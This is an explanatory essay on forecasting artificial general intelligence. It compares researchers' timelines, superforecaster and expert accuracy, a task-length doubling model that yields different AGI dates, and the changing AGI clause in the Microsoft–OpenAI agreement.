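Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, covering the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

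Legg has kept the same date since 2011, when he gave it on his blog, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years*. He did not call the target "minimal" then, but the article describes it as roughly average human intelligence. That is close to what he now calls minimal AGI, so the new label does not seem to lower the bar much.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Legg's colleague at Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. His AGI can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, so it corresponds to Legg's full AGI. Legg's dates for full AGI fall entirely within Hassabis's range, and Hassabis seems much more cautious only because they define AGI differently.

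Yann LeCun cannot give a date for AGI because he denies that general intelligence exists. But in October 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade, to build machines that understand the world, remember, plan and reason at a human level. That is not far from Hassabis's range, so their argument over whether human intelligence is general has little effect on their dates. LeCun's more important disagreement is over method, since he doubts that larger language models will lead to human-level AI.

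Legg's sequence may also be wrong. In 2026, AI systems made mathematical discoveries that would be exceptional for a person, while agents working on research projects still failed to keep track of a deadline. A machine could therefore do some of what he expects of full AGI before it does everything he expects of minimal AGI.

### Did it help to know AI or to know forecasting?

Forecasting AGI draws on at least two fields, AI and forecasting, and few people have practised both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the AI experts they surveyed may lack general forecasting skill. 80,000 Hours adds that a researcher can succeed by specialising in one type of algorithm without learning much about trends across the field. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but may lack expertise in AI.

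The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
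| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four results more accurately than the other group, and gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability. But they still thought the Olympiad result very unlikely, and neither group gave any of the four an even chance.

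The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

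The two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions whose answers were known, and both clearly outperformed educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a simple program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than belonging to either group did.

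AI researchers made a much larger error about mathematics, despite their expertise. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, in which the median date for such a solution was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026. The researchers may have judged how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person, even though the two often differ, as Moravec's paradox holds.

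Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who has argued since 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, also reports his own errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A definition of AGI based on test scores could therefore be met well before one based on economic effects.

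The difference between the groups has since narrowed or reversed on some questions. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. But the groups still differ about how much AI could speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon triple in speed, so that six years of progress would take only two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

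Success with these short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted that year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. Forecasters of AGI also lack the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential, since nobody who predicted AGI in 2050 knows yet whether they were right. AI forecasters may eventually help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill extends to other kinds.

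### One path of progress, three dates

A simple model shows how much the definition alone can matter. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In May 2026 it reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Suppose that this length doubles every 4.5 months, which was Eli Lifland's estimate in April, and that models do equally well at every other kind of desk work. The time until a model can handle tasks of *h* hours is then

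4.5 × log₂(*h*/3.1) months

One forecaster says that AGI must be able to do any desk task that takes a person a month, or about 167 hours. Another requires a year, or 2,000 hours. A third also includes physical work. Suppose that the physical tasks a machine can do are a thousand times shorter, about 11 seconds in May 2026, but grow at the same rate. This adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10, doublings. The last column shows what happens if every doubling takes nine months:

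| AGI can do | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if doubling takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of any desk work | 5.7 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A year of any desk work | 9.3 | 2029 | 2033 |
| A year of any work | 19.3 | 2033 | 2040 |

The three forecasters agree completely about the technology, but their dates are five years apart if progress is fast and ten years apart if it is slow. Definitions therefore matter most to people who expect slow progress. If the length doubled every two months, all three dates would fall within about two years.

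The argument from human narrowness casts doubt on the assumption that all desk work improves at the same rate. If AI learns more slowly where developers have to rely on expert opinion, as in much legal work, the nine-month column may be more accurate for those tasks even if the 4.5-month column is right for software. AI would then not meet a definition of AGI that covers *every* kind of desk work until it could do the kind that improves most slowly. A forecaster who takes this problem seriously can expect superhuman AI programmers in 2028 and still put AGI in the 2030s.

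### When money depended on the definition

For several years, a definition of AGI affected Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, one of the most valuable in the technology industry. Microsoft first invested in 2019, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI as its charter defined it, and could therefore end Microsoft's access to new models by deciding that a vague condition had been met.

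In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This is easier to measure than the charter's "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with generality. A narrow system that discovered a few very successful drugs could pass, while a broadly capable one might fail if competitors quickly copied it.

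In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI existed. The change took the decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, but the panel would still have needed a definition.

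In April 2026 the companies avoided the problem by dropping the AGI clause, The Decoder reported. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Five months later Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, but the share of revenue OpenAI owed Microsoft did not depend on whether he was right.
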